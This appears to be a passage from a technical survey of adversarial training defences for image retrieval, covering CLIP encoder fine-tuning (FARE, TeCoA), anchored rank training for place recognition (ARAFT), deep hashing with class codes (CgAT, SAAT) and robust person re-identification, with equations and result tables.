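The choice of negative can also depend on the attack. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trained face recognition models against edits that change features such as age, pose or expression while keeping the person recognisable. It altered only the anchor, then picked the most similar face of another person in the batch as the negative. A negative picked before the attack could be the wrong one, because the attack may move the anchor closer to someone else.

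## Pulling attacked images back to a fixed clean target

Whichever images an attack perturbs, a triplet loss depends only on how far apart the network places them. Under a strong attack, the network can lower this loss by crowding all its vectors together. Another group of defences makes crowding costly by giving each attacked image a fixed target:

L = average of |f(x′) − t|²,

where f is the network in training, x′ an attacked image and t the target vector for that image. In SES, the clean vectors moved with the network in training. Here the target comes from a frozen copy of the original network or from a code that represents the image's class.

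### What a collapse costs

Suppose the network collapses and gives every image the same vector c, which has length one like the targets. If t̄ is the mean of all the targets, the loss is 2 − 2c·t̄. The best choice of c points in the same direction as t̄, which gives

loss after collapse = 2 − 2|t̄|.

One vector cannot match many different targets, so this loss rises as the targets spread out and their mean gets shorter. For a large set of images, |t̄|² equals the mean cosine similarity between pairs of targets. If a working network's attacked vectors all lie at a distance s from their targets, its loss is s², so collapse lowers the loss only if s is above the threshold in the last column.

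| Mean cosine between targets | Loss after collapse | Shift above which collapse lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

With the usual triplet loss, by contrast, collapse costs only the margin of 0.2, however different the images are.

Partial shrinkage has a similar threshold. This example ignores the scaling to length one. Suppose a target lies 1.0 from the centre of the embedding and an attack can move the image's vector 0.4 towards the centre. The loss is 0.4² = 0.16. If the embedding shrinks to half its size, the clean vector is 0.5 from its target and the attack adds another 0.2, so the loss rises to 0.49. But if the attack could move the vector by 1.5, shrinking to half size would lower the loss from 2.25 to 1.56.

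A fixed target therefore resists collapse but does not rule it out. At a budget of 8/255, the undefended CUB model had an average shift of 1.76, which is above every threshold in the table. Starting with a smaller budget keeps the shifts lower while the network becomes more robust. The protection is also weak if the original network already places all images close together.

### Staying close to the original network

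FARE, a method for fine-tuning a pretrained image encoder, uses only this kind of loss. If φ₀ is the frozen original encoder and φ the copy in training, the loss for an image x is

L(FARE) = maximum over δ of |φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)|².

FARE needs no labels, captions or triplets. It compares the vectors before they are scaled to length one, so if the model collapses to a constant output, the lowest loss it can reach is the variance of the targets, which it gets by outputting their mean. Since δ can be zero, the loss also limits how far the embeddings of clean images drift from their original positions.

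Since smaller shifts leave less room for reordering the gallery, FARE can help protect a ranking without using one in training.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested FARE on image retrieval. They fine-tuned encoders on ImageNet for two epochs with a budget of 4/255. They compared FARE with TeCoA, which trains CLIP to match attacked images with the names of their ImageNet classes.

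The task was to find other pictures of the same landmark in galleries of about 5,000 photographs of Oxford and 6,300 of Paris. The table shows mAP (%) on clean queries and under attack. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, ViT is a vision transformer, and DINO is an image encoder trained without labels.

| Encoder | Fine-tuning | Oxford | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | None | 44.7 → 0.9 | 74.6 → 2.4 |
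| CLIP, ConvNeXt | FARE | 42.2 → 33.4 | 64.1 → 58.6 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | TeCoA | 34.1 → 32.1 | 58.8 → 57.4 |
| CLIP, ViT | None | 47.2 → 1.0 | 74.3 → 2.8 |
| CLIP, ViT | FARE | 37.0 → 29.2 | 59.7 → 55.9 |
| CLIP, ViT | TeCoA | 31.6 → 27.9 | 53.1 → 49.8 |
| DINO, ViT | None | 36.6 → 1.0 | 63.5 → 4.8 |
| DINO, ViT | FARE | 33.0 → 30.6 | 57.5 → 54.0 |

FARE kept most of the retrieval accuracy under attack. It lowered accuracy on clean queries by 2.5 to 14.6 points, depending on the encoder and the city. TeCoA lowered clean accuracy more in every comparison, probably because matching class names does not preserve the differences between images of the same class. Under attack, the two methods were much closer, and with ConvNeXt they differed by about one point.

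The test attack may favour FARE because it maximises the embedding shift that FARE trains against and uses the same budget as training. An attack on the ranking itself might do more damage.

Croce and colleagues also tested the models on unsafe images, using an attack with a different aim and a budget of 8/255, twice that used in training. They gave each query the class of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled images, which were safe, pornographic or in between. The attacker pulled pornographic images towards 16 safe ones, using the encoder's gradients but without seeing the gallery. The original CLIP model with ConvNeXt detected 4.2% of the attacked images, down from 91.6% without an attack. The FARE version detected 75.0%, down from 92.2%. It was less reliable on safe images that an attacker had made to look unsafe, recognising 50.6% of them as safe.

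The makers of LAION-5B, a public dataset of images and captions, filtered out unsafe images with a detector consisting of a small classifier on top of a CLIP encoder. The same attack reduced this detector's detection rate from 99.6% to 28.2%, even though the attacker used only the encoder. Croce and colleagues then combined the detector with the FARE model and rejected an image if either one flagged it. The combination detected at least 91.0% of attacked unsafe images, but attacks on safe images could make it reject about nine in ten of them.

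FARE can improve clean accuracy. On NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgements about which of two images looks more like a third, fine-tuning a ConvNeXt CLIP model with FARE raised agreement with people from 87.2% to 90.6%. Under a 4/255 attack, agreement was 74.3%, compared with 0.0% for the original model. Neither increasing the attack from 50 to 1,000 steps nor adding a gradient-free attack changed the result, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

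### Combining an anchor with a ranking loss

FARE treats all movement away from the target alike, whether or not it changes the search results. ARAFT (anchored rank-adversarial fine-tuning), the method of Kira and colleagues for recognising places from photographs, adds losses that depend on the ranking:

L = L(clean) + L(rank) + |f(x′) − f₀(x)|².

L(clean) is the loss that originally trained the model, computed on clean images. L(rank) trains the model to rank a correct picture first for the attacked query x′. The last term, the anchor, pulls the attacked query's vector back toward the one that the frozen original model f₀ gave the clean query. All three terms have equal weight.

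For the rank loss, the correct picture p is the hardest positive, the one farthest from the query, as described earlier. The loss compares it with the five nearest pictures of other places, using a smooth estimate of its rank:

r = 1 + Σ σ( (d(x′,p) − d(x′,n)) / 0.05 ).

The sum runs over the five wrong pictures n. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as its input increases, so a wrong picture adds almost 1 if it is clearly closer than p and almost 0 if it is clearly farther away. The loss is then

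L(rank) = 0.01 · log(1 + exp((r − 1.5)/0.05)),

which is small when r is below 1.5 and grows steadily above it.

For example, suppose the correct picture is at distance 0.60 from the attacked query and the wrong ones are at 0.55, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. The estimated rank is 1.92, close to the true rank of 2, and the loss is 0.084. If training moves the nearest wrong picture from 0.55 to 0.65, the estimated rank falls to 1.46 and the loss to 0.003.

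A training batch holds four photographs of each of 20 places. One photograph of each place serves as the query, and a five-step PGD attack perturbs it. The attack budget rises to 4/255 on the schedule described earlier. Every three epochs, the nearest-neighbour check for collapse runs on 256 validation images, and training stops if the average overlap with the original model falls below 15%.

Before the experiments, Kira and colleagues decided that the defence should lower clean R@1 on the validation set by at most five points. From each run, they kept the most robust checkpoint within this limit and the most robust one overall. They measured robustness by robust R@1, the average R@1 under attacks of 2/255 and 4/255. They compared ARAFT with plain adversarial training, which used the same attacks, positives and schedule but had no anchor and used an ordinary margin loss for the ranking.

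The original models had a robust R@1 of zero. With ARAFT, the best checkpoint within the five-point limit on clean R@1 loss reached 47.3% for SuperVLAD and 55.3% for BoQ. Plain adversarial training never produced a checkpoint that met the limit. After three epochs, it had lost 9.5 points of clean R@1 on SuperVLAD and 6.9 on BoQ, while ARAFT had lost 2.2 and 1.4. With a ten-point limit, plain training reached only 21.7% and 28.7% robust R@1. It overtook ARAFT once it had lost 14.3 and 13.0 points of clean R@1, and its robust R@1 peaked at 56.1% and 58.3%.

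The next table gives R@1, in per cent, averaged over four test sets. The attack used 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For each defence, the table shows the most robust checkpoint, regardless of how much performance it loses on clean images.

| Model | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | Original | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SuperVLAD | Plain adversarial | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
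| SuperVLAD | ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
| BoQ | Original | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BoQ | Plain adversarial | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| BoQ | ARAFT | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 |

ARAFT kept about ten more points of clean R@1 than plain training and was roughly as robust at 2/255, but plain training was clearly more robust at 4/255. At 8/255, twice the training budget, ARAFT retained 0.0% to 6.4% R@1 across the test sets, compared with 0.4% to 31.0% for plain training. ARAFT is therefore the better choice when attacks are weak or clean accuracy matters most, and plain training is better when strong attacks are the main concern.

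The results on BoQ are encouraging because Kira and colleagues tuned all the settings on SuperVLAD and applied them to BoQ unchanged. But both models use the same type of DINOv2 backbone, so the results do not show that the settings would suit a very different network.

### What the anchor contributes

Kira and colleagues also trained SuperVLAD without the anchor. That run defended the closest correct picture, so it is fairest to compare it with an anchored model that did the same. Without the anchor, no checkpoint stayed within the five-point limit. The most robust one lost 11.1 points of clean R@1, though it reached 50.8% on the validation set, compared with 42.1% for the anchored model.

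The test sets show the same trade-off. On MSLS, a collection of street photographs from many cities, removing the anchor lowered clean R@1 from 60.4% to 50.0% and raised R@1 at 4/255 from 10.3% to 19.8%. On Nordland, which tests recognition across seasons, clean R@1 fell from 70.4% to 58.0% and R@1 at 4/255 rose from 2.4% to 8.0%.

Kira and colleagues explain that a rank loss allows any arrangement that keeps attacked queries closer to the right pictures than to the wrong ones, even if it destroys useful structure from pretraining. This fits the rapid early loss of clean accuracy in plain training. The anchor rules out many of these arrangements, which explains why it can be a hindrance at larger budgets, where a different arrangement may be more robust.

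We can learn more from these experiments about preserving accuracy than about preventing collapse, because plain adversarial training did not collapse either. It probably avoided collapse because it started from a well-trained model, raised the budget gradually and kept the original loss on clean images.

The anchor's weight also matters. Doubling it in the full method reduced the clean loss on the validation set from 4.6 to 3.7 points, but robust R@1 fell from 47.3% to 44.3%. In shorter runs that defended the closest picture, the best robust R@1 within the limit was 35.4% at the standard weight, 4.8% at a tenth of that weight and 30.7% at ten times that weight. The smooth rank loss made less difference. With the closest picture as the positive, it and an ordinary margin loss both reached a robust R@1 of 42.1%.

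In short runs with the first four or eight blocks of the DINOv2 backbone frozen, robust R@1 within the limit was at most 0.15%. The early blocks apparently have to adapt before the later ones can rely on them.

Four checks on SuperVLAD found no sign of gradient masking:

- At 4/255, 100 steps of APGD and 20 steps of PGD gave results within 0.4 points of each other on every test set.
- Using 500 steps, or restarting the attack from three points, did not change R@1 on MSLS.
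- At a budget of about 32/255, R@1 fell to zero.
- R@1 never rose when the budget increased.

Kira and colleagues did not run gradient-free or transferred attacks on the defended models.

The main weakness is lower clean accuracy on photographs unlike the training data. The table shows how many points of clean R@1 each defence lost on each test set, again for the most robust checkpoints.

| Test set | SuperVLAD, ARAFT | SuperVLAD, plain | BoQ, ARAFT | BoQ, plain |
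|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 1.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| MSLS | 9.4 | 22.7 | 9.4 | 21.9 |
| SPED | 21.1 | 26.9 | 23.6 | 29.3 |
| Nordland | 17.0 | 34.9 | 18.8 | 41.0 |

ARAFT lost 17 to 24 points on SPED and Nordland, where season and lighting differ strongly from the training photographs. Fine-tuning alone explains only part of this, since a SuperVLAD model that Kira and colleagues fine-tuned without attacks lost 1.8 points on SPED and 6.5 on Nordland. The anchor ties the model to its original vectors only on training images, so its vectors for other images can still drift. Because the anchor needs no labels, Kira and colleagues suggest also applying it to unlabelled photographs from places where the system will be used, but they have not tested this.

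### Class codes as targets in deep hashing

Large image collections often use deep hashing to save storage and time. The network turns each image into a short binary code, usually of 16 to 64 bits, and the system ranks images by Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two codes differ. If each bit is −1 or +1, the distance between codes b and c of length K is

D(b,c) = (K − b·c)/2.

A low Hamming distance means a high dot product. Rounding to −1 or +1 has no useful gradient, so training and attacks use the network's outputs before rounding, which lie between −1 and 1.

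The first adversarial training method for deep hashing, ATRDH (2021), pulled the codes of attacked images towards those of the clean images. Wang, Lin and Li (2022), in *CgAT*, replaced the individual image's code with a centre code for its class. The centre code should be close to the codes of all related images and far from those of all unrelated ones. Since Hamming distance adds up over the bits, each bit can take its best value separately:

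centre code = sign( mean code of related images − mean code of unrelated images ).

If a bit averages 0.1 over the related images and 0.4 over the unrelated ones, the centre code has −1 for that bit. This happens even though most related images have +1, because +1 is more common among the unrelated images.

During training, seven PGD steps with a budget of 8/255 push an image's outputs away from its centre code, and the network then learns to bring them back. The attack maximises −(centre code · output)/K, which the network is then trained to minimise. Training also keeps the original hashing loss on clean images.

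Wang and colleagues recalculate the centre codes as the network changes, so the codes are not completely fixed. The codes still resist collapse because taking the sign restores small differences between class averages to full size. With two classes, for example, the centre codes are exact opposites in every bit where the class averages differ, however slightly. If the two classes are equally common, a constant output has an average loss of zero on those bits, while outputs that match their centre codes have a loss of −1. This difference in loss disappears only if the class averages become identical.

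The table shows mAP, in per cent, for 32-bit codes on three collections of photographs. All attacks are white-box with a budget of 8/255. The earlier attacks are six methods from previous work, and the table gives the lowest mAP any of them reached. The centre-code attack is a 100-step version of the one used in CgAT's training.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Best earlier attack | Centre-code attack |
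|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | Undefended | 84.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| FLICKR-25K | ATRDH | 76.7 | 38.2 | 28.0 |
| FLICKR-25K | CgAT | 77.1 | 49.9 | 37.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | Undefended | 82.2 | 17.2 | 9.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | ATRDH | 70.4 | 46.1 | 30.8 |
| NUS-WIDE | CgAT | 72.1 | 63.0 | 54.4 |
| MS-COCO | Undefended | 60.5 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| MS-COCO | ATRDH | 48.0 | 29.2 | 22.6 |
| MS-COCO | CgAT | 54.1 | 40.4 | 34.2 |

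CgAT was more robust than ATRDH on all three datasets and slightly more accurate on clean images. But the new attack lowered CgAT's mAP by a further 6 to 12 points, so the older attacks had made both defences look stronger than they were.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023) developed this kind of attack further in *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval*. Their version concentrates on the bits it has not yet clearly flipped and takes about 0.04 seconds per image. On NUS-WIDE, one ATRDH model built on the hashing method DCH had an mAP of 46.3% under SDHA, an earlier attack that pushes a query away from related images, and 21.7% under the new attack.

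SAAT, a closely related defence from *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also uses class codes calculated from related and unrelated images. Its loss has three parts: the distance of the attacked image from its class code, the original hashing loss on clean images, and a small penalty for outputs far from −1 or +1, which reduces the error from training on unrounded outputs.

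Averaged over four code lengths, SAAT raised mAP under its own class-code attack by 24.9 points on FLICKR-25K, 38.3 on NUS-WIDE and 21.2 on MS-COCO compared with no defence, and beat ATRDH by 6.7 to 11.6 points. Yuan and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as slight, but the average drop in their results is about 9 points on FLICKR-25K, 17 on NUS-WIDE and 7 on MS-COCO.

Yuan and colleagues compared SAAT with ATRDH on NUS-WIDE, using every combination of three hashing methods and four networks. SAAT had a higher mAP in all 12 cases, both on clean images and under the class-code attack. Under attack, SAAT's mAP ranged from 34.3% to 54.2%, compared with 5.9% to 11.3% without a defence.

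Attacks that steer a query towards a chosen class were harder to stop on FLICKR-25K than on NUS-WIDE. Yuan and colleagues measured the attacks' success with a version of mAP that counts images of the attacker's class as correct. SAAT lowered this score from an average of 88.9% to 75.3% on FLICKR-25K and from 73.3% to 40.0% on NUS-WIDE.

Class codes suit hashing because hashing systems are already designed to give related images similar codes. They are less suitable when the order within a class matters, since all images with the same labels have nearly the same target. They also require labels, unlike the frozen vectors in FARE. The hashing experiments took training images and test queries from the same collections, with the same set of labels, so the results are weak evidence of robustness on new classes, which the usual CUB, CARS and SOP tests measure.

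## Robust training for person re-identification

Person re-identification is the search for one person across several cameras. Unlike in the deep-hashing experiments, no one in the test set appears in the training set. An attacker may want to hide someone from the search or make it return the wrong person.

Most experiments use two datasets, Market-1501 (Market) and DukeMTMC-reID (Duke). Market has 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras, and Duke has 36,411 images of 1,404 people from eight. About half of the people in each dataset are in the training set, and the rest are in the test set.

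### Training with a classifier, ranking without it

Re-identification models usually train with two losses, cross-entropy and triplet. A classifier on top of the embedding predicts which person in the training set an image shows, and its cross-entropy loss trains the whole network. The triplet loss applies directly to the embedding vectors. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses batches of 16 people with four images each, hard triplets and a margin of 0.3. This is not the team behind EST and ACT. After training, the system discards the classifier, because its outputs stand for people who will not appear again, and ranks images by the distance between their embeddings.

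The classifier probably makes collapse less likely. With Market's 750 training identities, a collapsed network has a classification loss of about log 750, or 6.6. The triplet margin brings the total to about 6.9, compared with 0.2 in the CUB experiments, so an attack would have to raise the loss much further before collapse would reduce it. This may explain why re-identification models can train on strong attacks without the limits on hardness that ACT and HM impose.

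Person re-identification discards the classifier after training, so an attack on the classifier may hardly change the ranking. It can push two pictures of a person across the same class boundary while leaving them close together. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, compared such an attack with one on distances. On Market, the attack on the classifier reduced a ResNet-50's mAP from 77.5% to 52.9%, while the attack on distances reduced it to 0.4%.

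Part of a defence's robustness may lie in its classifier. To test this, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images, froze the encoder and retrained only the classifier on clean images. Accuracy under PGD fell from 54.0% to 50.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.1%. With a ResNet-50, accuracy under PGD fell from 53.1% to 50.2%.

The drop of about three points suggests that most of the robustness is in the encoder. This is only indirect evidence about re-identification, however, because the experiment replaces a robust classifier with an ordinary one, whereas a re-identification system compares distances between vectors.

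Zhou, Zhao and colleagues made a more direct comparison in re-identification, training one ResNet-50 on attacks against the classifier and another on attacks against embedding distances. When the test attack moved each query away from its own clean vector, the first model had an mAP of 36.3% on Market and the second 45.4%. Under their strongest test attack, the gap was smaller, at 26.2% and 28.4%. The second model also had a higher clean mAP, 67.2% compared with 64.2%. Training on distance attacks therefore worked better, but training on attacks against the classifier still produced a fairly robust embedding, even though the classifier is discarded after training.

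### From stored attacks to fresh ones

An early defence by Bai and colleagues computed its training attacks only once:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. Treat each training image as a query in turn and use the finished model to create attacked images.
3. Train a new model on the clean and attacked images together, and use it in place of the first.

The attack, later known as metric-IFGSM, takes repeated gradient steps, as PGD does, to increase the distance between pictures of the same person. The perturbation budget was 5/255.

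This training lowered clean mAP on Market by only 0.8 to 1.8 points for three networks trained with cross-entropy loss, but by 8.0 points for a ResNet-50 trained with triplet loss. On a stored set of attacked gallery images, it raised the cross-entropy ResNet-50's mAP from 0.4% to 74.1%.

However, that test used perturbations computed from the original model, and an attacker with the new model's weights can compute new ones. In a comparison by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, such an attack at 8/255 reduced the mAP of a model with stored-set training to 0.30% on Market, compared with 0.20% for an undefended model. The perturbation budget was larger than the one Bai and colleagues used, which may explain part of the failure, but the model had mainly learned to resist one fixed set of perturbations.

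The obvious remedy is to attack the current model afresh at every step, as Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020) did in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*. An attack on distances needs at least one other point, which they call a guide. The attack increases the distance to a pushing guide, which is another picture of the same person, and reduces the distance to a pulling guide, which shows someone else.

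If the attacker has no other pictures, the Self Metric Attack (SMA) makes a slightly altered copy of the image and moves the two apart. This is close to the attack in EST, which maximises the embedding shift. With more pictures, the Furthest-Negative Attack (FNA) combines both kinds of guide. If x′ is the attacked image, it maximises

Σ d(x′, p) − Σ d(x′, n),

where p runs over other pictures of the same person and n over pictures of the person whose images are farthest away.

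Neither kind of guide is ideal alone. Pushing can move the query into an empty part of the embedding, where its true matches may still be the nearest images. Pulling towards a nearby person can leave the query close to its true matches, whereas pulling towards the farthest person moves it away from them and into a group of wrong matches. Bouniot and colleagues found that pushing mattered more at small budgets and pulling at larger ones, and that combining them always did more damage than using either alone.

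The defence GOAT (Guide-Sampling Online Adversarial Training) draws guides from the training set for each image in a batch, attacks the current model and trains on the resulting adversarial images. The two tested versions were one without guides, which uses SMA, and one with four pushing guides and one pulling guide.

Wei, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Person Re-Identification by Adversarial Training With Dynamic Attack Strategy*, varied the attack budget during training. This raised mAP under FNA with a budget of 8/255 from 8.57% with earlier adversarial training to 12.70% on Market, and from 7.47% to 11.15% on Duke. Clean mAP stayed at about 70% on Market and rose from 57.3% to 59.0% on Duke.

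### Training on universal perturbations

Yang, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers*, built a defence around universal perturbations, which apply the same change to any picture. Their version changes an image x to

x′ = f(x) + δ.

The function f shifts colours slightly, as a different camera might, and δ is a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. The two changes together stay within a limit of 8/255. The attacker learns both from training images by reversing the triplet loss, which moves an attacked image away from a picture of the same person and towards the farthest picture of someone else.

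A model trained on one such attack may not resist others. Yang and colleagues therefore used meta-learning, which judges each update by how well it carries over to other data. The other data came from PersonX, a collection of computer-generated pictures of virtual people. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the loss L on a batch of real images, with half as many attacked images added.
2. Make a trial update of the weights, w′ = w − α∇L(real, w), where α is the learning rate.
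3. Compute the loss of this trial model on clean and attacked pictures of virtual people.
4. Return to the original weights w and update them to reduce L(real, w) + L(virtual, w′).

The second loss is low only if learning from the real images also helps with the virtual ones. The table shows what each component added, measured by mAP (%) under the combined attack.

| Training | Market | Duke |
|---|---|---|
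| Undefended | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Real images only | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| Meta-learning with a second real dataset | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Virtual images mixed in, no meta-learning | 21.3 | 16.7 |
| Meta-learning with virtual images | 31.7 | 24.9 |

Virtual images helped even without meta-learning, but combining the two worked best. The combination lowered clean mAP from 78.2% to 75.5% on Market and from 66.7% to 56.2% on Duke. Meta-learning also raised training time from 31 to 271 seconds per epoch.

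Yang and colleagues also trained the full method with each loss separately. On Market, mAP under attack was 15.4% with cross-entropy alone, 26.1% with the triplet loss alone and 31.7% with both. The triplet loss acts directly on the vectors and contributed more, which fits the concern about the discarded classifier.

The test perturbations apparently came from the undefended model, and the defended model had been trained on the same attack. These results therefore cannot show how the defended model would perform against a white-box attack. The protection also depended strongly on the perturbation budget, and mAP on Market fell to 4.3% under the same kind of attack at 12/255.

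### Colour changes and rescaling

Clothing colour is one of the main clues in re-identification, and attacks often disturb it. In *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*, Gong, Huang and Chen (2021) tried to make models less dependent on colour without training on attacks.

One training method replaces one or two of an image's red, green and blue channels with a greyscale version or a sketch that emphasises outlines. It applies each change to only a small share of the images, and sometimes only to a rectangle within the image. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2021) described an earlier version of the idea in *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect*. Replacing random patches with greyscale even improved clean accuracy, raising mAP on Market from 71.6% to 74.9%.

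The second part of the defence, applied at test time, shrinks each image to 110 × 50 pixels, enlarges it to 220 × 100, shrinks it again and then resizes it to the network's input size of 256 × 128. This blurs fine perturbations while preserving the person's outline.

With both parts, clean mAP fell from 72.2% to 70.3% on Market and from 62.3% to 57.8% on Duke. Under metric-IFGSM with a budget of 5/255 and 15 steps, mAP rose from 4.3% to 27.8% on Market and from 5.8% to 16.3% on Duke. Under SMA, mAP rose from 11.1% to 60.1% on Market and from 10.4% to 39.5% on Duke.

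Performance on clean images drops only slightly for such large gains in robustness, but much of the protection comes from the rescaling. With standard re-ranking, mAP on Market under metric-IFGSM was 13.0% without a defence, 28.7% with the colour training and 56.8% with rescaling added. Resizing has a usable gradient, so an attacker who knows about it can compute a perturbation that survives it. It is unclear whether the test attacks did so. Gong and colleagues suggest randomly varying the sizes to counter such an attacker, but give no results for this.

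Their attacks also seem to have been fairly weak. Under SMA, their undefended model had an mAP of 11.1%, whereas Yang and colleagues' had 0.2%, though the larger budget of 8/255 in the latter test explains some of the difference. Metric-IFGSM reduced their model's mAP to 4.3%, while Bai and colleagues' attack of the same type and budget, applied to the gallery instead of the queries, left 0.4%.

This may be why stored-set training looks much better in Gong and colleagues' tests. With re-ranking, it kept an mAP of 41.3% under metric-IFGSM, compared with the 0.30% under FNA described above.

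### The dual-invariant method

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues returned to training on newly generated attacks on distances and added four components. They called the method "dual-invariant" because it aims for vectors that change little under attack and features that also work for people outside the training set.

The first part balances the training data. Some people appear in many more pictures than others, and some appear mostly in front of one camera. A diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise, produces extra pictures of people with few examples and pictures in the style of other cameras for people whose images lack variety. Models trained on the balanced data still perform better on some people than on others. With the full method, the standard deviation of mAP across people on Market was 22.7 points.

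The second part changes the size of the perturbations. FNA first attacks each training image with eight steps and a budget of 5/255. If x̂ is the result, the network trains on

x′ = x + 1.5 · (1 − ω) · (x̂ − x),

where ω is a random number between 0.3 and 0.8. This rearranges the two steps that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues describe, which first lengthen the perturbation by half and then mix the result with the clean image. Although they call the technique an extension, it usually makes the perturbation smaller. The factor 1.5 · (1 − ω) ranges from 0.30 to 1.05 and averages about 0.68, so the largest pixel change averages about 3.4/255. It exceeds the original 5/255 only about 7% of the time. In effect, the network sees attacks of many sizes, much as it does when the budget varies.

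The same part softens the labels. Hard labels train the classifier to assign all the probability to the correct person. Softened labels give some of it to other people, with a little extra for the farthest person, towards whom FNA pulled the image. The change is slight, since with ω at 0.5 the target is 0.92 for the correct person and about 0.005 for the farthest.

The third part adds a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the vectors of clean images from those of attacked ones, while the embedding model is trained to make them indistinguishable. This loss is added to the classification and triplet losses with a weight of only 0.001.

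The last part is meta-learning without a second dataset. Each batch is split three to one. The model makes a trial update on the larger share, and its loss on the smaller share after that update helps determine the real update. As in the method of Yang and colleagues, this favours updates that also help with images outside the current training set.

### How much the new parts add

The table compares the main defences on a ResNet-50 by mAP (%) under white-box attacks on the queries, with a budget of 8/255 and 16 steps. Wei and colleagues supplied the first four rows, apparently including the undefended model, and Zhou, Zhao and colleagues ran the other three.

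| Training | Market, clean | Market, FNA | Market, SMA | Duke, clean | Duke, FNA | Duke, SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.49 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 68.83 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Stored attacks | 76.85 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 69.56 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Earlier adversarial training | 69.69 | 8.57 | 22.85 | 57.29 | 7.47 | 18.46 |
| Varying budget | 69.79 | 12.70 | 32.14 | 59.04 | 11.15 | 26.09 |
| Fresh attacks on the classifier | 64.24 | 26.18 | 36.32 | 53.60 | 22.34 | 33.40 |
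| Fresh attacks on distances | 67.20 | 28.38 | 45.38 | 54.47 | 23.76 | 40.40 |
| Dual-invariant | 68.50 | 31.99 | 50.13 | 55.29 | 26.02 | 40.74 |

The new parts of the dual-invariant method add 3.6 points of robustness on Market and 2.3 on Duke. On Market, the full method reaches 31.99%, compared with 28.38% for Zhou, Zhao and colleagues' own baseline, which trains on FNA without the new parts. They also report 8.57% for earlier adversarial training, a figure they copied from Wei and colleagues. Of the 23.4-point gap between that figure and the full method's, 19.8 points come from differences between the two setups.

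Even a change in batch size can have a larger effect. The baseline's mAP under FNA on Market was 30.7% with batches of 32 images and 23.1% with batches of 256. The dual-invariant method beat the baseline at every batch size tested, scoring 33.4% and 26.6% at these two, so its advantage seems real. But the baseline with batches of 32 came within 1.3 points of the full method with the standard 64. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues report the best of three runs, which makes small differences less certain.

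Each of the four parts, when added alone to the baseline, raised mAP under FNA on Market by 1.1 to 2.6 points. The varied perturbations and softened labels together helped most, and meta-learning helped least. The separate gains add up to 7.1 points, about twice the gain from all four together, so the parts' effects partly overlap. On Duke, each part alone slightly lowered mAP under SMA, and only the combination raised it.

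The results also hold for APNet, a different network that uses attention to focus on parts of the image. Wei and colleagues report that, under FNA, the dual-invariant method kept an mAP of 37.4% on Market and 29.6% on Duke, while the method with varying budgets reached 14.1% and 13.0%.

All these defences take much longer to train than an undefended model. On Market, an epoch took 21 seconds for ordinary training of a ResNet-50, 329 seconds for the baseline and 546 seconds for the full method. The full method takes about two-thirds longer than the baseline, although Zhou, Zhao and colleagues describe their training times as comparable.

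### Clean accuracy and new datasets

In the table above, the dual-invariant method loses 10.0 points of clean mAP on Market and 13.5 on Duke. The true loss is probably larger, because the undefended and defended models come from different setups. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues trained both undefended and defended models themselves for a larger network, ResNet-101, and for two other datasets, CUHK03 and MSMT17. CUHK03 is smaller than Market, and MSMT17 is larger, with 126,441 images of 4,101 people from 15 cameras. The next table gives mAP (%) on clean queries and under FNA at 8/255.

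| Dataset and network | Undefended | Fresh attacks on distances | Dual-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, ResNet-101 | 86.1 → 0.2 | 69.6 → 30.3 | 70.2 → 32.1 |
| Duke, ResNet-101 | 77.6 → 0.2 | 56.5 → 24.7 | 57.4 → 26.6 |
| CUHK03, ResNet-50 | 43.0 → 0.1 | 19.6 → 4.4 | 24.0 → 6.1 |
| MSMT17, ResNet-50 | 48.1 → 0.1 | 18.8 → 8.7 | 23.4 → 10.6 |

The dual-invariant method lost 15.9 points of clean mAP on Market and 20.3 on Duke. On MSMT17, it lost more than half of the original accuracy and still kept only 10.6% under attack. Its main benefit over the baseline on CUHK03 and MSMT17 was a clean mAP more than four points higher.

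R@1, which re-identification papers call Rank-1, falls less than mAP. With the dual-invariant method on ResNet-101, R@1 dropped from 94.6% to 89.3% on Market and from 88.1% to 78.3% on Duke. An operator who needs only one good match would notice the loss in accuracy much less than one who wants every appearance of a person.

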